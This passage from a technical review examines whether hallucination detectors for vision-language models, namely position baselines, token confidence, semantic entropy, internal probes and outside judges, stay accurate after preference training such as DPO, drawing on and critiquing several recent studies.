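Labels may also be less accurate for the newer models. CHAIR counts a word such as "phone" in "phone number" as an object. When the researchers used a language model to filter out such words, it removed 10 to 15% of the objects CHAIR had counted in the newer models' captions. The detectors' ranking stayed much the same, but faulty labels could still lower all their scores.

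Detector scores do not decline steadily across newer versions within a model family either. GLSim's score rose from 64.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B to 79.7% on Qwen3.5-9B, while the score for internal confidence fell from 77.1% on InternVL2 to 62.8% on InternVL3.5.

Another experiment suggests that a detector's performance depends on the architecture of the model whose internal signals it uses. Chen, Yang and colleagues had one VLM write a caption and another supply the signals for judging it. Contextual Lens always did worst with Gemma 4's signals, and GLSim always did worst with Qwen3-VL's, whichever model had written the caption. The weak results therefore seem to come more from how these models represent images and words than from the kind of errors in their captions.

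### What a change in caption layout could do

Preference training changes how captions are laid out. In Lee's comparison, RLAIF-V's captions stayed long but named fewer kinds of object. Many of the starting model's errors came near the end of its captions, so a large part of what training removes may come from the end too.

A detector that relies on position could then do worse even if the model perceived images exactly as before. As an invented example, take a detector that flags every object in the second half of a caption. With only two possible scores, its AUROC is

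AUROC = ½ + ½ · (share of invented objects in the second half − share of real objects there)

A detector that flags every object in the second half of a response has an AUROC of 75% if 80% of the invented objects and 30% of the real ones are there. If training removes mostly late errors, so that only half of the remaining errors are in the second half, AUROC falls to 60%. Training that removed early errors would raise AUROC. In both cases, the remaining errors could be as easy for a person to spot as before.

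This is an inference from the position experiments and from Lee's captions. Nobody has yet measured how much preference training shifts the position of a VLM's errors, or whether SVAR and PAS change as a result. Measuring the position baseline before and after training would require only the captions and their labels. If the baseline fell by as much as a detector's AUROC, the shift in error positions would be a likely cause of the detector's decline. If the baseline stayed the same while the detector got worse, a change in the model's internal signals or in the errors themselves would be more likely.

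## Do detectors based on the model's own confidence still work after preference training?

Training after pretraining usually makes a language model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. A fixed confidence threshold then misses many more errors, and detectors that compare repeated answers can fail on the questions where the model is most certain. But the model's confidence often still ranks right answers above wrong ones, in some cases better than before. Nearly all of this evidence comes from text-only models, and much of it compares a pretrained model with a fully trained one, so it mixes the effects of instruction tuning and preference training. No one seems to have published a test of a confidence-based detector on a vision-language model before and after preference training.

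### How preferences turn into certainty

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer grows. The model of preferences behind DPO also gives the ideal size of that gap. For two competing answers,

odds after training = odds before training × (preference odds)^(1/β)

Suppose a VLM has a 50% chance of calling the object on a stove a kettle and a 30% chance of calling it a saucepan, which gives odds of 1.7 to 1. If 60% of judges prefer "kettle", the preference odds are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the preference odds are raised to the power of 10, and the ideal trained model gives odds of 96 to 1 for "kettle". With β = 0.5, the odds would be only 3.75 to 1. In both cases, the final confidence depends on the judges and on β, not on how often the object really is a kettle.

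If the judges always agree, or if each pair has only one judgement, the ideal gap is infinite, so every update widens any finite gap further. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this property to explain overconfidence. They argue that a model without the relevant knowledge can widen the gap only by making its top choice more extreme.

The argument has two weak points. The gap can grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the preferred answer becomes no more likely. The updates also shrink quickly, to under 4% of their original size once β times the gap reaches 4. So unlimited overconfidence is mathematically possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much a real training run produces.

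### Calibration, ranking and repeated samples

Higher confidence does not necessarily harm a detector. If training raised every answer's confidence but kept the answers in the same order, the AUROC of that confidence would not change. What would change is calibration, which researchers usually measure with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

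ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that is 95% confident on average in a group of answers, but right about only 70% of them, has a calibration error of 0.25 in that group. A user can correct for this by choosing a new confidence threshold, but no threshold can fix confidence scores that don't reliably rank correct answers above wrong ones.

Repeated sampling is more fragile, because ten samples give only a coarse estimate of a probability. For example, a hypothetical model might give each of its wrong answers a probability of 80% and each of its right answers 90%, with the rest going to a single alternative. A detector that uses these probabilities directly separates right from wrong answers perfectly, while one that draws ten samples and counts how many differ from the model's answer has an AUROC of 73%.

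If training then triples the log-odds of every answer, the probabilities become 98.5% and 99.9%. The first detector is still perfect because the probabilities still differ. But all ten samples now agree for 86% of the wrong answers and 99% of the right ones. Ten samples are too few to distinguish them reliably, so the second detector's AUROC falls to 57%.

### Errors made with 95% confidence

Huang and colleagues compared five pretrained text-only models with the instruct versions their developers released. They asked each model 22,267 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and defined a confident error as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 95%. For example, Qwen3-8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with a confidence of 98.9%.

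The table compares the pretrained and instruct versions of each model. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Here *d*′, used earlier for yes/no answers, measures how well the 95% threshold separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 1.5 → 1.1 |
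| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 1.6 → 1.5 |

After preference training, confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, and the calibration error rose from at most 0.10 to between 0.26 and 0.40. This is a serious problem for any system that accepts every answer above a fixed confidence threshold. Part of the increase in confident errors comes from a general rise in confidence, since confident right answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong still rose by a factor of three to ten.

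Preference training damaged the ranking of answers by confidence less than the headline figures suggest. *d*′ fell clearly for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and changed little for the other three models. Even the lowest value, 1.1, corresponds to an AUROC of just under 80% if confidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. This is a rough estimate from a single threshold, but it is well above the 50% of a detector that no longer works.

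The study's counts are also inconsistent. In the main results, Qwen3-8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768, a 35-fold increase. In the appendix, which divides the same questions by dataset, it goes from 92 to 924, a tenfold increase. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points in the main results but rises by 9 to 15 points in the appendix. The appendix counts imply a higher *d*′ throughout, but it falls for every model, for example from 3.3 to 2.1 for Mistral-7B. It is therefore uncertain how much the ranking got worse, though both sets of counts imply that confidence remained informative.

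### How much of the increase comes from the prompt?

Huang and colleagues gave the pretrained models an instruction and two worked examples before each question. They gave the instruct models each question in the usual chat format, without examples. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of training, they also gave three instruct models a bare prompt with no chat format.

| Model | Pretrained, with examples | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, bare prompt |
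|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They attribute the vast majority of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their figures don't support this. Removing the chat format eliminated 47% of Mistral-7B's confident errors, 59% of Qwen3-8B's and 83% of LLaMA-3-8B's. The remaining errors were still 4 to 14 times the pretrained figure, so training clearly matters, but the chat format matters about as much or more.

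The bare prompt also differs from the one the pretrained models received, although the paper describes them as identical. It lacks the instruction and the two examples. Examples can raise or lower a model's confidence by showing it what form the answer should take, so even the comparison between the first and last columns reflects a change in prompt as well as a change in model.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, give a useful way to think about this. A model can be unsure which answer is right, and it can be unsure how to begin its reply. The probability of a particular reply combines the two:

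*p*(reply) = *p*(answer, given the format) × *p*(format)

Suppose a model would choose option A 70% of the time but starts its reply with a letter only 20% of the time. The letter A then gets a probability of only 14%, so the model appears very unsure even though it strongly favours A. He et al. found this pattern in pretrained models given no examples. Five examples fixed the format, and the larger models' confidence then matched their accuracy well. The same examples barely improved the calibration of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, which were overconfident with or without them. Format therefore explains some, but not all, of the differences in confidence between pretrained and fine-tuned models.

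### The claim that semantic entropy fails

*The Alignment Paradox* reports that semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models but 0.51 on instruct models, hardly better than guessing. If this held generally, sampling-based detectors would not work on most models now in use.

The paper gives the two figures in one sentence, without naming the models, and no table supports them. The surrounding text is about confident errors, and if the figures cover only confident answers, that would explain much of the result. An answer of three tokens with an average confidence of 95% has a probability of 0.95³, or 86%, so most new samples will repeat it, whether it is right or wrong. At a temperature of 0.7, which makes sampling less random, 68% of Mistral-7B's confident errors persisted. Selecting answers by their confidence therefore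 removes most of the variation that semantic entropy measures.

A separate test on confident answers fits this reading. Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two instruct models. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 53.5% on Mistral-7B and 51.6% on Qwen3-8B. The answer's probability did better, at 66.1% and 72.3%, and the entropy of the model's final output distribution did better still, at 68.6% and 73.2%. As in the invented example above, small differences in probability remain, but ten samples cannot show them. However, some of the published figures must be wrong, because the paper also lists an AUPRC of 98% and 100% for the sampling method, which is impossible for a detector that does little better than chance on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

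Even the better signals are of limited use on these questions. Rejecting the 20% of confident answers with the lowest probability raised accuracy among the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

### What does preference training add to instruction tuning?

This cannot be answered by comparing pretrained and instruct models, but Huang and colleagues also tested two model families whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints. Tülu 3 starts from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Zephyr from an earlier version of Mistral-7B. The last stage of Tülu 3's training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check for correctness.

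| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, pretrained | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| + instruction tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| + DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| + RLVR (Tülu 3) | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 186 | 6% | 3.15 |
| + instruction tuning | 13 | 14% | 1.98 |
| + DPO (Zephyr) | 655 | 17% | 0.70 |

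In the Tülu 3 family, instruction tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 4.1, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. DPO added the largest number of these errors, but its 2.4-fold increase is far smaller than the 10- to 35-fold increase from pretrained to instruct models. The 2.4-fold increase is the relevant figure for VLMs, because their starting model has usually been through instruction tuning already.

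Most of the larger, 50-fold increase in Zephyr's confident errors after DPO is an effect of answer length. Wrong answers averaged 3 tokens in the pretrained model, 12.5 after instruction tuning and 41 after DPO. A full sentence contains many words that the model could have replaced with others, and these lower the average probability to below 95% even if the model is certain of the fact. With a threshold of 80%, the instruction-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the pretrained model's 1,341. The share of confident answers that were wrong, which is less sensitive to length, rose only from 14% to 17% with DPO.

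The entropy of the first token, which does not depend on answer length, fell at every stage in both families. It does depend on format, since a model may split its probability between starting with a name and starting with "The". He et al. tested the same stages of Zephyr on multiple-choice questions, where they could measure format separately. Instruction tuning left the model's confidence in its choice unchanged, and DPO raised it sharply. In AlpacaFarm, a family based on the original LLaMA-7B and trained with PPO instead of DPO, confidence rose at both stages. These results are good evidence that preference training itself can make a model more confident in its answers, even on subjects that its training data hardly cover.

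Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that RLHF did not significantly increase calibration error on any of three tasks, even after three passes. They first trained LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction data, which made its calibration worse, and then applied RLHF with PPO. However, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA also prevented most of the damage from instruction tuning in their experiments, so it may also have protected the model during RLHF. The model was already badly calibrated before RLHF, which left less room for further harm.

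### Does the amount of preference training matter?

Huang and colleagues also ran DPO themselves, on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 3,000 preference pairs. One pass through the data added 15 or 26 confident errors to the initial 1,615, depending on which of the paper's tables is correct. Calibration error rose slightly, from 0.357 to about 0.378. As the theory predicts, confident errors fell as β increased, from 1,701 at β = 0.05 to 1,630 at β = 0.1 and 1,595 at β = 0.2, which is fewer than before DPO.

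Longer training had a much larger effect. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 confident errors, 49% more than at the start, and its accuracy had dropped from 47.8% to 43.8%. Many developers would stop well before then. Training therefore does concentrate probability, but an ordinary short run of DPO may add very little to this concentration if the model is already overconfident.

The closest test of detectors before and after DPO is in the same paper and again covers only answers with at least 95% confidence. The figures are AUROC in percent.

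| Detector | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with a capped gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 53.5 | 50.8 | 65.8 |
| Probability of the answer | 61.2 | 56.4 | 71.4 |
| Entropy of the final output distribution | 68.6 | 61.5 | 78.1 |

All three detectors got worse after DPO, by 3 to 7 points, but it is hard to know how much weight to give this. The first and third figures in the "before" column are identical to those for Mistral-7B-Instruct in the earlier test, which used ten samples instead of five. The second differs from the earlier result of 66.1%. The paper identifies the checkpoint before DPO only as "Reference SFT". DPO also changes which answers reach 95%, so the detectors may have been tested on different questions before and after.

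The capped version is Huang and colleagues' proposed remedy. It stops rewarding a wider gap once β times the gap reaches a limit, which is lower when the reference model is less sure of its first token:

limit = *M*₀ · e^(−γ · *H* ÷ log *V*)

*H* is the entropy of that token and *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. With the main settings, *M*₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, and a vocabulary of about 33,000, an entropy of 0.9 lowers the limit from 3.8 to 3.5, so the adjustment for uncertainty is small. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, a fixed limit did about as well as the adjustable one. The fixed limit left 142 confident errors, compared with 138 for the adjustable limit and 153 for ordinary DPO. Having a limit matters more in long training. After ten passes, the model trained with a limit made 1,480 confident errors and kept its accuracy, while ordinary DPO made 2,137 confident errors.

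### Worse calibration with a better ranking

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion to Huang and colleagues. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models before and after post-training on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and reported that post-training improved both calibration and AUROC. They measured confidence from token probabilities, from a number the model states, and from the hedging in its wording, as scored by another language model.

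Their detailed results for token probabilities do not match that summary.

| Qwen3 model | Calibration error | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.546 → 0.579 | 57.5 → 57.0 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 → 0.539 | 56.0 → 61.6 |
| 4B | 0.324 → 0.418 | 57.3 → 65.4 |
| 8B | 0.310 → 0.363 | 56.5 → 57.2 |
| 14B | 0.270 → 0.292 | 59.5 → 70.0 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.253 → 0.269 | 55.8 → 73.3 |

Post-training inflated the token probabilities, and calibration got worse at all six sizes, as it did in *The Alignment Paradox*. But the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better at five of the six sizes, where AUROC improved by as much as 17.5 points. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from treating calibration and ranking as the same thing.

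Stated confidence improved in both calibration error and AUROC at every model size. For the 14B model, calibration error fell from 0.335 to 0.266 and AUROC rose from 62.4% to 70.4%. Hedging gave mixed results in the smallest models and modest gains in the larger ones. Part of the improvement in stated confidence may reflect better instruction following. The prompt asked for an explanation, a letter and a number from 0 to 100 in a fixed layout, and pretrained models have not been trained to follow such requests. The researchers discarded an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence score.

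The token measure also differs from Huang and colleagues' because it averages over the whole response, including the explanation, so it partly reflects how predictable the model's reasoning is. Wrong reasoning may contain more unlikely words than correct reasoning, and a detector could use that difference even when the model gives its final answer letter a probability close to 1.

The explanation that the models wrote before answering may also be why repeated sampling performed better in this study. Tao and colleagues drew ten responses from each post-trained Qwen3 model and measured how often they contradicted the original answer. AUROC ranged from 62.8% for the smallest model to 81.7% for the 32B model, where token probability reached only 68.8%. Huang and colleagues reported just 51% for semantic entropy. Small differences in wording early in an explanation can lead a model to different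 answers, so the samples vary more than direct answers of two or three words would. Tao and colleagues also scored all valid answers, not just the most confident ones. They did not run the sampling test on the pretrained models, so the results don't show whether training made this method better or worse.

Qwen3 can also produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In this mode, the 14B model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 80.9%, compared with 70.0% in the ordinary mode, and its calibration error fell from 0.292 to 0.090. Accuracy rose from 63% to 83%, which explains some of the improvement in calibration. Reasoning before answering can evidently affect a detector as much as the model's training does.

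### Training that makes repeated answers easier to compare

Repeated samples can differ in wording or meaning, but only differences in meaning help detect errors. Training that makes the wording more uniform could therefore improve a sampling-based detector, even if it also makes the model more confident.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, found gains of this kind after supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three instruct models on 2,500 questions from each of three question-answering datasets in turn, using LoRA and two related methods, and tested seven detectors before and after. Accuracy rose by at most 6 points. Detectors based on repeated answers or on the answer's probability improved in average AUROC for every model and dataset, by up to 14 points. For detectors based on token entropy, the change ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 9.

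Fine-tuning all the weights gave a similar pattern. Semantic entropy improved by 5 to 14 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, which Huang and colleagues also used, its AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 78.7% to 84.2%. Its AUROC on the instruct model before this training was therefore already far above 51% when the test included all the model's answers, which is strong evidence against a general failure of semantic entropy on instruct models.

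Hu and colleagues attribute the detectors' gains to more uniform answers. They measured uniformity by the variation in length among sampled answers, and detectors improved where this variation fell. To test the explanation, they took a LLaMA-3.2-3B without preference training and added examples of short answers to its prompt. On two datasets, the examples did not reduce the variation in length, and the sampling detectors got slightly worse. The third dataset was SQuAD, where the model can copy its answer from a passage in the prompt. There, the standard deviation of answer length fell from 4.7 to 2.4 tokens, and the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 71.5% to 76.7%.

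The SQuAD result suggests that a uniform answer format can help without any change to the weights. The other two datasets provide less evidence about the cause, because the prompt failed to make the answers uniform. On one, it nearly doubled the variation in answer length.

Preference training did not consistently improve error detection by probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, although it did consistently improve detection based on the models' answers. When Hu and colleagues tested a probe on NQ-Open, its AUROC fell by 1 to 5 points for all three models and all three training methods. On TriviaQA, it rose by 4 to 6 points for LLaMA-3.2-3B but hardly changed for the other two models. On SQuAD, it rose for two models and fell for Mistral.

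In a probe test by Huang and colleagues, the internal signals were about as informative after ten passes of DPO as before. AUROC went from 75.3% to 77.4% in the middle of the network and from 80.9% to 80.4% near the end. The test reportedly used 2,000 confident errors from each model, but the paper counts fewer than that for two of its three models, so the source of the examples is unclear. Taken at face value, the result suggests that DPO can inflate the output probabilities while leaving usable evidence of errors inside the model.

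These models were trained on correct answers to questions very similar to the test questions, not on preference data, which generally reward many qualities besides correctness. The comparison still matters for VLMs because preference data that target hallucination also teach the model about the kind of output that the detector will later check.

### What to expect for vision-language models

There is little evidence on VLMs. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no significant difference in VLMs' calibration before and after visual fine-tuning, but that stage is supervised, so we can't infer from this result whether DPO or RLHF changes calibration. Detecting hallucinations by word probability gives an AUROC of 72% on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, but there seems to be no corresponding figure for RLAIF-V, which is preference-trained.

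General preference data and hallucination-targeted data could have different effects. The formula for the ideal odds is the same whatever the judges' reasons for preferring an answer. If they reward an assured tone, training raises confidence in both right and wrong answers. If they check each object against the image, training mostly raises the odds of real objects over invented ones, which should help a detector that uses word probabilities. But training could make the model more confident in errors that the judges regularly miss.

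In Lee's test on captions written by the starting model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V training had made invented objects far less likely relative to real ones. RLAIF-V's probabilities should therefore be good at finding errors in those captions.

But a detector usually has to check captions that the trained model writes itself. These contain few of the invented objects that training has made unlikely. Most of the remaining errors are ones to which the model still gives a high probability, so its confidence cannot flag them. After training, word probability could therefore become better at detecting errors in other models' captions and worse at detecting them in the model's own. Neither prediction has been tested.

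The text-only results are harder to apply to long captions. Most of them concern a single short answer, where confidence in the whole answer is nearly the same as confidence in the fact. In a 90-word caption that mentions a bench, the average confidence over all tokens is a poor indicator of whether the image shows one. A detector has to use the probability of the word "bench" itself, which also depends on how many other things the model could have mentioned at that point. Training that narrows the choice of objects would raise the probability of the remaining ones, whether or not they are in the image.

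Using the starting model to score object words might avoid some of these problems. The trained model would write the caption, and the starting model, whose probabilities preference training has not changed, would compute how likely each object word is. He et al. used a related idea for text, adjusting a trained model's confidence using the better calibrated pretrained model. When Lee tried to restore missing objects, the starting model's confidence was moderately good at separating real candidates from invented ones. The starting model had named those candidates itself, so results could differ for the trained model's words.

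Researchers could test this with two public models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and RLAIF-V, by having both describe the same photographs and then having each score both sets of captions. If AUROC fell only on RLAIF-V's captions, whichever model scored them, the errors remaining after preference training would be harder to detect. If AUROC fell only when RLAIF-V did the scoring, the cause would be RLAIF-V's probabilities. The comparison should use first mentions at similar positions in the captions, because position alone strongly predicts errors on MSCOCO, and report calibration and AUROC separately.

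## Do internal probes and outside judges still work after preference training?

Internal probes and outside judges can probably still work after preference training, but a probe may need retraining. Researchers have trained accurate probes for many recent VLMs, including one whose developer had already used DPO. In text-only models, however, a probe trained on one model lost much of its accuracy when it was used without retraining on a fine-tuned relative of that model. An outside judge avoids that problem, but its scores can exaggerate an improvement, especially if it also helped to choose the answers. No published study seems to report AUROC for the same probe or judge on a VLM before and after preference training, so all of this evidence is indirect.

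### What a direct test needs

A direct test would have a starting model and its preference-trained version describe the same images, then label both sets of captions in the same way. This is enough to test an outside judge. Testing a probe also requires choosing which model's activations the probe is trained on and which model is run on the preference-trained model's captions.

| Model that reads the captions | Model the probe learned from | What the result would show |
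|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Starting model | Whether an existing probe survives the update |
| Trained model | Trained model | Whether the trained model still holds usable evidence of its errors |
| Starting model | Starting model | Whether the old model and its probe can check the new one |

The test also needs more captions than usual, because the trained model makes few errors. For a detector with an AUROC of 85%, tested on 1,000 object mentions from each model, the margin of sampling error is about 4 points either way at LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rate of 14.4%. At RLAIF-V's rate of 3.4%, there are only 34 errors and the margin grows to about 8 points, so a real drop of 5 points in AUROC could go unnoticed.

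### Predicting an error before the first word

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, tried to predict hallucinations before a VLM writes anything. They gave eight VLMs 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, and two thirds of the questions were yes/no. GPT-4 marked each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a reference answer. On a sample of 200, its labels matched the consensus of three people 97% of the time.

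They then trained probes, which are small neural networks, on activations recorded just before each answer. One probe used only the image encoder's output. Another used the language model's activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already combined the image and the question. The error rates below are calculated from the published rates for each question type, and the last two columns give AUROC in percent.

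| Model | Answers with a hallucination | Image-only probe | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 10.8% | 67.4 | 93.5 |
| Molmo (7B) | 12.7% | 68.3 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 5.8% | 78.7 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 (5.6B) | 10.1% | 61.7 | 90.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (8B) | 15.6% | 61.1 | 90.3 |
| SmolVLM2 (2.2B) | 12.2% | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 9.9% | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| FastVLM (7B) | 9.0% | 68.3 | 61.4 |

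The last-token probe reached 91.5% on Qwen2.5-VL. The abstract's figure of about 79% is for the image-only probe. FastVLM is the exception, with no probe above 71%.

Qwen2.5-VL is the most relevant of the eight models because Alibaba trained it with DPO. It made the fewest errors, and a probe could still predict them about as well as in LLaVA-NeXT, which made nearly three times as many. Errors can therefore still leave internal signs after preference training. But there is no matching score from before DPO, so we can't tell whether DPO made Qwen2.5-VL's errors easier or harder to predict.

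The probes get part of these scores by recognising hard questions rather than individual mistakes. The VLMs got 47% of questions about time and video wrong but only 7% of attribute-recognition questions, so a probe could do well just by telling these two types of question apart. Within the small group of time and video questions, the last-token probes averaged 45.6%, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers sorted all the questions by error type, the average was 87.8% for objects, 80.4% for attributes and 70.8% for relations. Weighted by the number of questions, the average within types is about 81%, compared with 87% when all types are mixed.

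A probe that detects hard questions is still useful for deciding when a VLM should decline to answer. It can't show which object in a caption is invented, because it gives a single score before the VLM writes the caption. If preference training mainly removed object errors, a larger share of the remaining errors would involve relations between objects, which these probes predicted least accurately.

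### Probes that score single words

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, built a probe that scores individual words. For each attention head, they measured how it divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's question and the answer so far. They averaged these shares over correct words to get the head's normal pattern, then described each new word by how its shares differed from that pattern.

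For example, a head might normally give the image 30% of its weight, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it gives the image only 20% at the word "bench", the departure is −2. The final detector replaces the shares with logarithms of the ratios between them, which gives three numbers per head, or 3,072 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability.

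On object words in MSCOCO captions, the AUROC ranged from 92.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 97.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The best untrained detector in the Princeton study reached 79.3% on Qwen3-VL. The two studies did not score exactly the same words, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer models still contain evidence of their errors, which fixed formulas such as SVAR do not extract.

Some of the probe's success may come from token position, since the share of attention on the answer so far tends to grow as the answer gets longer. Wang, Jin and colleagues showed that the heads' departures remained consistent after they removed the usual effect of position, but this check did not measure how much position adds to the AUROC.

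The scores on yes/no questions are even higher, at 97% on average, but they are less informative. The researchers supplied some of the answers instead of letting the VLMs generate them, so many of the "hallucinations" were answers the model would not have given. LLaVA-1.5-7B's own probability for the answer already had an AUROC of 93.3% on POPE. After preference training, the errors that matter are the wrong answers the model still gives, and those are probably harder to detect.

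In another experiment, they reversed a model's own "yes" or "no" whenever the probe flagged it. LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on POPE rose from 86.4 to 89.3, and Qwen3-VL's from 89.5 to 92.4. The reversals must therefore have corrected more answers than they made wrong, even for a model that was right about nine times in ten.

### The same probe can score 75% or 91%

Comparing probe scores across papers is risky. In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network that compresses the outputs of all attention heads into 256 numbers, discarding what does not help predict hallucination. They reported an AUROC of 75.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO captions. Wang, Jin and colleagues ran the same method on the same VLM with about as many photographs and got 91.0%. One likely reason is that the original study read the activations at the end of each sentence or labelled passage, while the later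 one read them at the object word.

The choice of test questions matters as much. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) trained a separate classifier for each attention head and each layer, then combined up to ten of the most useful ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their best AUROC was 87.4% on CRAG-MM and 76.2% on MMMU-Pro, both visual question-answering benchmarks. Including the HALP result, AUROCs for this one unchanged model span 15 points. If one paper tested a starting model and another tested its preference-trained version, a difference of that size would be weak evidence about the effect of the training.

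Probes can also transfer poorly between tasks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained probes on POPE's yes/no questions and applied them to descriptions. A simple probe on the model's hidden states lost 32% of its performance, while the probe they designed lost less. On POPE, blurring the images, rotating them or changing their brightness lowered the simple probe's AUROC from 94.7% to 76.9%, and theirs from 96.5% to 88.8%. A probe's design therefore affects how much performance it loses when activations shift, and this could also be true when preference training causes the shift.

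Retraining a probe takes little computing, and Wang, Jin and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled words of each kind gave most of the full performance. However, errors are rarer after preference training, so collecting them takes more labelling. Finding 300 invented objects would require labelling about 2,100 object mentions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with about 8,800 from RLAIF-V.

### Moving a probe into a fine-tuned model

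A developer might prefer to keep the old probe. The evidence on whether this works comes from text-only models, and the results of two studies seem to conflict.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7B with Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of it. For each model, they collected questions it knew the answers to but sometimes got wrong when the prompt contained conflicting or misleading text. They then trained linear classifiers on the model's activations before it answered, to predict whether it would be wrong. Classifiers trained and tested on Goat did as well as those trained and tested on Llama-2, or slightly better. Classifiers trained on one model and tested on the other did much worse in both directions, though still better than chance.

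So fine-tuning had not destroyed the evidence of errors, but it had changed how the model represented it. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the direction in which right and wrong answers differ, and *b* is a constant. Fine-tuning can rotate that direction. If right and wrong answers were 2 standard deviations apart along *w*, the probe's AUROC would be 92%. After a rotation of 60 degrees, the old *w* would capture only half of the distance and AUROC would drop to 76%, assuming that the activations vary equally in all directions. A probe retrained on the new direction would be back at 92%.

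Fine-tuning can also shift every score by the same amount, which can make a fixed threshold less accurate but doesn't change the ranking. Simhi and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. The two models also had different sets of labelled questions. The paper describes Goat as fine-tuned, not preference-trained, so the loss after DPO could be larger or smaller.

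Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had five instruct models write long factual answers, and used Claude with web search to label the names, dates and citations as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. The researchers then trained a probe on each model, together with LoRA adapters that let the model adjust slightly to the task. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 2 to 4 points of its AUROC on its own model's answers.

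Simhi and colleagues applied a probe trained on one model to a different model. Obeso and colleagues instead kept each probe on the model it was trained on and gave that model text written by the other, so only the text changed. Their probes also assessed each name after it had appeared, which is easier than predicting an error in advance. On one of their datasets, Simhi and colleagues reached over 90% accuracy in most layers once the classifier had access to the answer.

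A probe that reads another model's text is an outside judge. It requires an extra run of its own model, but that model only has to read the text, not generate any. The advantage is that updating the model that wrote the text doesn't change the probe or the model that supplies its activations.

### Can the starting model's probe check the trained model?

This approach could suit VLMs. A developer could keep a copy of the model from before preference training, along with its probe, and run them on each image and the caption that the preference-trained model wrote for it.

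The attention-head study offers some evidence that a VLM's activations can reveal hallucinations in captions it did not write. InstructBLIP wrote all the captions in M-HalDetect, one of the study's benchmarks. Its own activations gave an AUROC of 83.7%, and the other five models' gave between 82.3% and 85.9%, so writing the captions evidently gave InstructBLIP no advantage. However, each model's probe was trained on captions from this same source, whereas a probe trained on the starting model before preference training would face a different mix of errors afterward.

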